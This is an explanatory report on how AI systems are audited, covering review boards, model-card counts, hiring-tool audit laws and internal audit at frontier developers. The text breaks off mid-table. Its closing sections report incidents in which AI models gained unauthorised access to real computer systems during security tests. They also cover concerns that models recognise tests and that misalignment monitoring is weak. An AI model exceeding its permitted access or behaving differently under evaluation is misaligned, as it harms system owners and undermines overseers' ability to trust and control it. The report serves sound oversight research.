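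Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. Their interviewees preferred boards to a single responsible executive, who might lack time, knowledge or independence. But none of the organisations had compared products that went through a board with those that did not, so the conclusion rests on the interviewees' opinions. The researchers also chose to interview technical staff rather than executives, though executives may know more about why a board overruled someone or gave way.

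Both finance boards fitted into their companies' existing risk management. Ten of the 17 interviewees said that linking AI reviews to existing procedures helps the reviews succeed, while fewer named support from leaders. Thirteen said that tension with profit was an obstacle. Full approval at one health organisation could take over a year, although one finance company might approve a low-risk model almost at once.

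### Audit reports that lawyers keep private

Ten of the interviewees gave reasons why audits and assessments are hard to carry out, such as cost and unclear criteria. One said that audit paperwork is useless when a company hides it under legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. If lawyers commission an audit to give legal advice, the company may be able to withhold the report from someone who sues.

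This weakens the argument that a written report makes managers more careful because a court might read it. If the company expects to keep the report privileged, much of the extra legal risk disappears, and the head of product again has more reason to launch on time than to delay.

Legal privilege can also help, since auditors may write more frankly when they don't expect an opponent to quote them. The worst result would be a frank report that lawyers keep even the engineers from reading. One interviewee's remark shows that this problem worries someone in the field, but not how common it is.

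### How many companies audit their AI?

Surveys don't reliably show how common internal audits are. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini contacted people at 189 organisations they had already identified as involved in AI auditing. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns for mandatory audits. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 (37%) had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and only 12 described themselves as first-party auditors. These figures don't measure adoption, because the sample also included campaigners, academics and regulators, but they do suggest that few people did the work at the time. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

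Much higher figures come from the accounting profession. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 90% of internal audit functions now use AI and 77% include AI assessments in their audit plans. The 90% refers to using AI as a tool, perhaps to summarise contracts, rather than auditing it. The 77% is more relevant, but it covers planned assessments, which may not have been completed. It also counts a bank that plans to check one chatbot the same as one that plans to test all 300 of its models.

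The reliability of such percentages also depends on who answered the survey and who paid for it. Companies that sell software or consulting to auditors often sponsor surveys of auditors, and a sponsor that surveys its own customers will probably reach the audit departments most interested in technology.

In the survey, 80% of auditors reported at least one recommendation that went unheeded, which Ali and colleagues take as a sign that companies are unwilling to act. But a single case was enough for an auditor to be counted. If each auditor had made 20 recommendations and companies had carried out 92% of them, about 81% of auditors would still have seen at least one ignored. Companies may carry out far fewer than 92%, but the share can't be worked out from this survey.

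### What people can report about their own work

Employees are a good source of information about things that were never documented. Only the volunteers could tell Rakova's team that they were working unpaid, and only "Dave" could explain why he left. Interviews are also the best way to learn why a procedure fails. If ten people at different companies independently say that the review came too late, timing is probably a real problem.

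Interviews and surveys are weak evidence of how often something happens. An auditor who has handled 100 products will remember the five that caused arguments better than the 95 that were approved without one. People also have reasons to slant their answers. Ethics staff may stress the lack of support because they want more of it, while a manager may call fairness tests routine because that is the respectable answer. Ali's team met a director at a large technology company who said that ethical issues "rarely surface" there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

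Ali's team contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. These refusals add to the uncertainty, because those who didn't take part may have had the worst experiences or may have been content and busy.

Above all, staff can rarely tell whether an audit reduced harm. The hiring team would see the model's ratio improve but wouldn't know whether employers then hired more women.

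### What readers need before they act on an audit record

Auditors need to convince people who did not take part in the audit. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, showed audit records to four people who evaluate AI in online retail and asked what they would need to know before acting on them. The records came from 71 students who had tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, with and without help from AI agents.

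All four began with how often the attacks had succeeded, where, and how serious the failures were. They also wanted to see the failed attempts. Ten successes in 12 attempts mean something different from ten in 1,000, and readers can't tell the two apart if a report lists only the successes.

After that, they had different priorities. One would escalate any failure that involved privacy, fairness or company policy, however rare. Another looked first at the most common type of failure and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a filter around it, because the answer determines which team has to do the work. A third put severity before frequency. An auditor who knows who will read the report can put that reader's question first.

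They also wanted to repeat tests. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after engineers had made a fix, "to reproduce the same conditions". Another described a regular cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. For the hiring model, a record would need to include the test applicants, the model version and the cut-off score. Without these, nobody could tell whether a later ratio of 0.85 came from a better model or an easier test.

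The practitioners' last concern was the AI agents that had helped with the audit. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", meaning the software that attacks a system to find its faults. They asked how recent the agents' methods were and whether their attacks were becoming repetitive. Park and colleagues' findings give good reason to worry about the reports as well. Students submitted 150 of 160 agent-drafted reports unchanged. They also rated 43% of their tests as high or critical severity with AI help, compared with 14% without it. Better attacks may explain some of that gap, but a manager who reads "critical" needs to know whether a person made that judgement or merely accepted it.

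## Counts of published documents and reviews of compliance

Anyone can check whether a company has posted a model card, so a count doesn't depend on what employees remember or how they slant their answers to an interviewer. A count can also cover thousands of organisations, while an interview study usually covers a few dozen people. But researchers won't learn much from a count unless they separate three failures that need different remedies, which the hiring model can illustrate.

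| Failure | At the hiring company | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No document | Nobody writes a model card | Look for the card, after confirming that the company owed one |
| An empty document | The card has a "Limitations" heading above a standard disclaimer | Read the card and check what it claims |
| A complete document nobody uses | The card warns against using the model for senior posts, but the sales staff never open it | Check who opened it, or whether anyone decided differently |

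### Model cards on Hugging Face

Most developers who share a model on Hugging Face choose whether to write a model card describing it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024) analysed 74,970 models that were on the platform on October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without a card were little used.

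Many of the cards left out the parts that an auditor would want most.

| Section of the card | Share of all cards that include it | Share among the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Software found these sections by searching for keywords, so it could miss a limitation that a developer described in unusual words. It also could not distinguish a careful section from an evasive one.

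Only 26.9% of the cards with an evaluation section gave results there. That is about 1,330 cards, or 4% of the total. The true number may be higher, because the software analysed sentences and could have missed results in tables. The reported results tended to be averages over a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely to replace such averages with results for each group.

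Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer. Developers typically wrote that a model was "not intended for production" or was not a diagnostic tool. A hospital can infer from such a disclaimer that the developer does not want to be blamed for a wrong diagnosis, but it cannot learn which patients the model misdiagnoses.

Tools that build models automatically had written 542 of the only 639 environmental sections, so the count can rise without anyone thinking harder. An automatic estimate of carbon emissions is useful, but it can't prompt the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped for when they opposed automating datasheets.

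These figures are four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a newer check of 100 Hugging Face cards for various kinds of model. More than 90% included the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 60% listed uses the model was unfit for, and about 20% addressed how to interpret its outputs. Documentation may have improved since 2022, but the two studies used different categories, and 100 cards are a small sample of those on the platform. Both studies found that cards covered technical details more often than warnings.

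### What happened when someone added the missing cards

Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on model cards outside a laboratory. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote cards for 42 popular models that had none or only a very short one. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

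The model cards were added in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the control group.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but this explanation is weak. They uploaded the batches in the weeks of November 7 and November 14, 2022, so Thanksgiving, on November 24, fell within the three weeks after both uploads. The holiday should also have affected the control group. There were only 42 models in all, so a few that happened to become popular could have produced the difference.

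Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence about safety. People may download a model with a good card because its page looks professional, without reading past the first paragraph. A good card should also reduce some downloads by turning away people whose needs the model doesn't suit. For example, a recruiter of executives might choose another model after reading on the hiring model's card that nobody has tested it on applicants for senior posts.

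The experiment does show that a missing card can be written quickly. At 40 minutes each, cards for all 42,859 undocumented models would have taken about 28,600 hours to write, or roughly a year's work for 18 people. But an outsider can only write down what is already known or easy to find out. If the developers never tested a model on older people, the card can report only that the test wasn't done.

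### Transparency scores for large developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that train large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. Each company gets one point for each of 100 items on which it gives enough information, such as the sources of its training data or how it enforces its usage rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025.

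| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own search for six |

The average is back near where it started, but the three editions measured somewhat different things. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies for reports, which provided new information on about 17 items per company. In 2025, they rewrote many of the items and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

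Several companies that had been scored before also lost points, so the fall isn't due only to new entrants: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new items may have been harder, so the clearest evidence of a real decline comes from items that stayed the same. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

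IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much effort a company put into reporting. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also scored well, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before signing a contract.

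Most companies published many test results for their main models but too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately explained how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task.

A transparency score is also weak evidence of the quality of internal audits, because a company could review every model thoroughly but score badly by keeping the reports secret, or score well by openly describing a feeble review. In 2024, the index led some companies to set up internal processes to prepare their reports, but the later fall in scores suggests that such gains don't last by themselves.

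### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotion. According to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), an employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These audits are external, but they are the best-studied case of what happens when companies have to publish audit results.

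The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares selection rates as the four-fifths rule does, but the law sets no minimum ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring decision, so an auditor could test only the hiring model and ignore how recruiters use its ranking.

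Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The count doesn't show whether the 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their use of it, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The hiring company's clients, for example, could argue that their recruiters give the ranking no more weight than the CV. The compliance rate would be 45% if only 40 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 6% if 300 did.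 Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of a violation because the employer decides whether it needed one.

The same discretion makes the published audits misleading as a group, because an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide, perhaps with a lawyer's help, that the law does not apply to it. Nearly all the audits that the students found had ratios above the familiar 0.8. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited, and 60 get ratios above 0.8 and 40 below. If 30 of the first group post their audits but only two of the second group do, the public sees 32 audits, 94% of them with ratios above 0.8.

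In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces New York City's Local Law 144. The comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. The 17 are unconfirmed, and some may concern the same company. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so the low official count reflected how the department conducted its reviews as well as what employers had done.

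According to a post on 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that carries the comptroller's announcement, the department also had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their AI use nor posted audits. Job applicants often didn't know the software was being used, so they had no reason to complain. Employers that posted nothing were hard to find and avoided the criticism that an audit with a poor ratio could bring. Fines start at $500, which is small compared with the cost of a discrimination suit.

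Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would help with missing audits but would do little for applicants unless the city also settles which employers have to publish an audit.

### Governments that have to document their own AI

Canada's federal government has a similar rule for its own departments. Since 2020, they have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before using software to make or support an administrative decision. The assessment is a questionnaire that rates the system's likely effects from level I (little impact) to level IV (very high).

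By spring 2024, departments had published only about 20 assessments, while a register compiled by academics listed around 300 uses of AI in the federal government. These counts don't give a compliance rate, because the directive covers only decisions about people and originally exempted systems already in use. A department that sorts satellite images with AI, for example, may not need an assessment. In late 2025, the government published its own register of roughly 400 AI systems, which gives outsiders a better starting point for asking why a particular system has no assessment.

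New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, a practice that the state comptroller examined in 2026. The city's spokesman told City & State (2026) that its latest annual report included a record number of tools, which may reflect greater use or more complete reporting of existing tools.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses AI for purposes such as choosing which tax returns to audit, and has had trouble with both its inventory of AI tools and its assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the inventory was incomplete. Staff cuts had also left the agency without enough skilled people to develop and support new AI tools.

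Six months later, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed how the IRS manages the risks of AI. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency has hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some. The inspector general also looked for evidence that staff had checked the data behind high-impact systems, whose outputs can seriously affect people. One of five cases had documents describing the tests, and the other four "did not have any testing documentation" (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

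IRS managers said that staff had done the checks but had not written them down. If that is true, taxpayers are no worse off today, but nobody can confirm that an undocumented check took place or repeat it when the data change. The managers agreed that better records would probably help them make decisions about risk, but the inspector general found that they "did not prioritize" writing or standardising the procedures.

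Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, but they show that a written rule was not enough to ensure compliance. The IRS's AI policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. It also lets a senior official overrule a colleague who decides that a system is not high-impact after all, a safeguard that New York's hiring law lacks.

The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026. Because these systems were already in use, an assessment that found a serious problem would come too late for the easy changes that Raji and colleagues hoped for. The agency also said it had already adopted the recommendation on data checks. It had agreed to both recommendations in an earlier review, TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), so an inspector who returns in a year should ask to see the records themselves.

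### Model information for clinicians

A US health-software rule is the nearest thing to a legal requirement for model cards. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health record systems have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's intended use, its training data, and how its makers tested it for validity and fairness.

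Regulators can check that a vendor has filled in the 31 fields, but that check doesn't show whether doctors ever open them, and the rule doesn't require vendors to report it. Hospitals could find out from their own software logs. If a hospital's doctors saw a sepsis warning 60,000 times in a year and opened the information behind it only 30 times, a vendor that had filled in every field would still have complied fully with the rule.

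Low readership might not matter if the right people read the documentation. A doctor treating a patient has no time to study a tool's training data, but the committee that chooses the hospital's software does. If its members read that the makers tested the tool only on adults and decide not to use it in the children's ward, the documentation has changed practice even if few others read it. A useful study would therefore examine what such committees read and whether they ever rejected or restricted a tool because of it.

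In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden on software companies. If doctors rarely open the information, it would be better to shorten it or write it for other readers than to let vendors stop disclosing it, because hospitals would then have to negotiate for the same facts in each contract.

### Companies that certify themselves

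The EU's AI Act turns a kind of internal review into a legal procedure. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) does the conformity assessment itself. Annex VI of the Act calls this "internal control" and sets out three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
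2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the design process, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. Annex VI does not require the checkers to be separate from the people who built the system. The engineers who built the hiring model could therefore assess their own work, which Birhane and colleagues would not count as an audit.

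The EU AI Act improves on New York's law in one respect. Under the text adopted in 2024, a provider that decides its system poses no significant risk, despite being on the high-risk list, must document its reasons and register the system. This exemption doesn't cover tools that profile individual applicants. Outsiders will be able to count entries in the public register, but only the authorities can request the technical documentation. They could therefore learn that many companies had declared their systems compliant, but not how well those companies had checked.

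The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI. Clause 9.2 requires an organisation that adopts it to carry out internal audits at planned intervals. The organisation must define the scope and criteria of each audit, choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records as evidence. An outside body can then certify that the organisation meets the standard.

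These audits check the management system rather than each model. Like AstraZeneca's auditors, the auditors check whether the organisation follows its own rules and those of the standard. The hiring company could earn a certificate by showing that it tests every model for bias, records the results and has a manager sign them. If an auditor found a signed record of the 0.65 ratio, they would still have to ask why the manager signed it.

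## Internal audit at frontier AI developers

Raji and colleagues wanted auditors to check one product against a company's ethical principles. That is harder with a general-purpose model because it has no single use and can cause harm before anyone buys it, for example if a hostile government steals it or an employee misuses it.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks in which they state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what protections they will apply if they find them. An auditor who uses a framework as the standard has to examine the whole company. For example, if tests show that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, the auditor needs to know whether the promised protections worked on release day and who could have delayed the release.

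### The case for a separate department

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving this work to a standing department that reports to the board. The proposal uses the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association. The first line is the staff who build and run the product. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

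The reporting line matters because the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had no formal authority and struggled whenever their work threatened to delay a launch. An auditor with direct access to the board can take a concern there even if a vice-president objects.

Schuett thinks frontier developers need an internal audit department because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and because it is hard to stop a deployed model from causing harm. The companies also did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. Schuett accepts that internal audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture it. It also depends on auditors recognising ineffective practices, which is difficult when experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. The case rests mainly on how internal audit works in other industries, not on results from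 an AI company.

### Three levels of audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a three-level design in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

| Level | A typical question | How quickly findings date | Cost and delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the safety filters hold when someone tries to get round them? | Quickly | High, and it can hold up a release | Theft of the model |
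| System | Would the company notice misuse and contain it? | More slowly | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low | Whether the technical controls work |

Findings about a model go out of date quickly because attackers invent new techniques and the developer soon replaces the model. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major release about every 110 days, so an annual audit of the newest model would examine roughly one release in three.

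Committees and approval rules change much less often, but an audit of them can miss a serious technical fault. When attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Auditors who read only the policies would probably have missed this.

The ratings in the table are Gomez and colleagues' judgements, and nobody has measured how long such findings stay accurate. Still, the ratings support a sensible schedule. Auditors can review governance once a year, but should return within months of a safety incident or an unexpected jump in capability. For a sudden problem, they can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Software can check some security controls continuously, though someone then has to audit the software. More frequent audits take up more of the safety staff's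 time, because they have to answer the auditors' questions.

### Who does the work and what they can see

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or combine the two. Outside auditors usually have more credibility but less access. An auditor recruited from the safety team might check controls they designed, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start sooner, but the company has to share sensitive information with it, and the firm may hope to sell the company other services.

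Gomez and colleagues prefer a combination of in-house and outsourced auditing, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff brings in specialists when needed. A company can change its initial arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audits in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

The conclusions auditors can draw depend on the evidence they can see. Organisation charts and written procedures show how a control is supposed to work, but auditors need interviews, incident records, system logs or the model itself to find out whether it does. The profession therefore distinguishes "reasonable assurance" from "limited assurance", which rests on less evidence. A board member who receives limited assurance should ask what the auditors were not allowed to see.

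Developers have good reasons to restrict access, since each person who can copy a model is another person a thief could steal it through. OpenAI reached a compromise with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, by letting it read the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate.

### From a risk to a closed finding

SMACTR assigns nobody to check that engineers have made the agreed fixes. Gomez and colleagues follow the IIA's standards, which do include follow-up. Their process has five steps:

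1. **Risk assessment.** The auditors rank the company's risks by likelihood and impact. In an invented example, a catastrophic cyberattack carried out with the model's help scores 15, and internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8.
2. **Audit plan.** They trace how the cyberattack could happen and mark each point at which the company could stop it, such as tests before release, safety filters and incident response. The board approves a schedule that puts the highest remaining risks first. The sample plan allows 100 days for the tests, 100 for the filters and 80 for incident response.
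3. **Fieldwork.** The auditors check whether each control is well designed, then whether it works in practice.
4. **Finding.** They report each fault to managers and the board, with a risk rating and a recommendation. Managers reply with a plan, an owner and a deadline.
5. **Closure.** The auditors obtain evidence that the owner has fixed the fault.

One of their illustrative findings is that the company keeps too little of each conversation in its logs for investigators to work out what caused an incident, because routine deletion removes key data before they can examine it. The auditors rate this as a medium risk, since a company that cannot find the cause of an incident is more likely to repeat it. They recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. Managers respond with a plan that depends on legal review and is due in the first quarter.

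Gomez and colleagues do not specify what should count as proof. The security team could change the setting on March 31 and send the auditors a screenshot, which would meet the deadline. But nobody could confirm before June 29 that a conversation survives for 90 days. Careful auditors would record the change in March and close the finding only after retrieving a sample of old conversations in the summer.

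If the security team misses the deadline, the auditors can tell the board but cannot change the setting. The board therefore needs a regular list of overdue findings. One finance company's review board in Hadley and colleagues' study kept a similar count.

### What the main developers have adopted

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that frontier developers mostly paid for narrow checks, such as security certificates and outside tests of particular capabilities. They found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

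Google and Meta are part of publicly listed companies, which normally have an internal audit function. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has also filed to list its shares. But an internal audit department can spend all its time on accounts and data security and never examine the safety framework. Companies rarely publish internal audit reports, and a high score on the transparency index would not show whether the department had examined the framework either.

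The nearest public example of an internal audit comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by two other employees and another by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The two employees reviewed their colleagues' argument about risk, which is useful but much narrower than auditing the company's controls.

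External reviews have spread further than internal audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the AI agents they use internally. Public evidence suggests that frontier developers have been more willing to let in outside evaluators than to describe an internal audit department.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

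Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a much longer assessment published in August, covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the earlier rating was "very low". It also notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, the kind of fault that a system-level audit is meant to find.

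Anthropic's eight-part argument for the "low" rating includes the claims that its models probably do not have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also expects to limit the harm from narrower faults. The company lists weaknesses in its argument, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

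On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented and says none affected its conclusions.

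The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance is temporary because each new model is likely to be more capable, and the safeguards will then matter more.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because a "low" rating is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models often receive it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods rate 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones "low", that rating should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If the methods gave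 that rating to just 5% of dangerous models, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. These led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Did Anthropic change anything?

Earlier reviews led to changes in the documents. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of a report on possible sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to publish similar changes. But revisions did not always resolve METR's concerns. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

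Preparing for an outside review brought a clearer benefit. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in August, when gathering transcripts for METR turned up a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. AstraZeneca's staff had likewise improved their procedures before the auditors reported anything.

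The same incidents also show that documentation can fail to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two model behaviours: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both behaviours in documents published with earlier models. Such behaviours are harder to remove than to describe, but staff who knew about them had a strong reason to check that the tests were cut off from the internet.

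Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training after the incidents to improve safety. The slowdown was a costly change in practice, but the incidents were a more likely cause than any risk report.

Anthropic also gave METR better access. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analyses, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The announcement came five days before METR published its critical review, so it was not a response to the publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised such access in September. No public document yet links the October review to any change in Anthropic's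 models or safeguards.

### Better access, but not for the public

METR used wider access for two studies it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

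METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but the reasons for them are harder to judge from outside. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. So a company can give up its veto over an assessor's conclusions and still decide how much of the supporting evidence the public sees.

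Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks published evidence is more urgent than verification. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. An auditor can check whether a company kept its logs for 90 days, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would undermine its developers. Published evidence would also let other scientists judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

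Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and says that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and by its own account some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it did publish conclusions embarrassing to Anthropic. The trial in Gujarat suggests that having someone other than the company choose the evaluator would be a partial remedy.

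### Anthropic's changed commitments

Even a fully independent auditor needs a standard to audit against, and Anthropic changed its own standard in February 2026. The third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped a commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally if the company could not show that the risks were under control.

Mowshowitz reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among the ways Anthropic had fallen short. Calvin also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considers weaker. He says it places no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally.

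Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays among the leaders, and he listed choices that had cost it money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. On this view, a company that stopped alone would lose influence while its competitors carried on.

This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral pause. But an auditor can no longer cite the commitment Anthropic dropped, just as an auditor can no longer cite Google's rule against weapons. The policy no longer commits managers to slow or stop if nobody can show that a new model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic may still choose to slow down, as it did with part of its training after the July incidents.

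The policy has kept changing. The August risk report lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An auditor therefore has to record which version applied when each decision was made. Otherwise, a later reader could think the risk had changed when only the rule had.

### What regulators require

A legal duty could stop a company from dropping an inconvenient audit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closest to requiring an internal audit function. Under commitment 8, signatories must assign and document responsibility for checking whether their processes for managing severe risks are adequate, and the results go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues explain that a company can use employees or outsiders for this work.

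Three US states have passed laws for large frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws' main terms.

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
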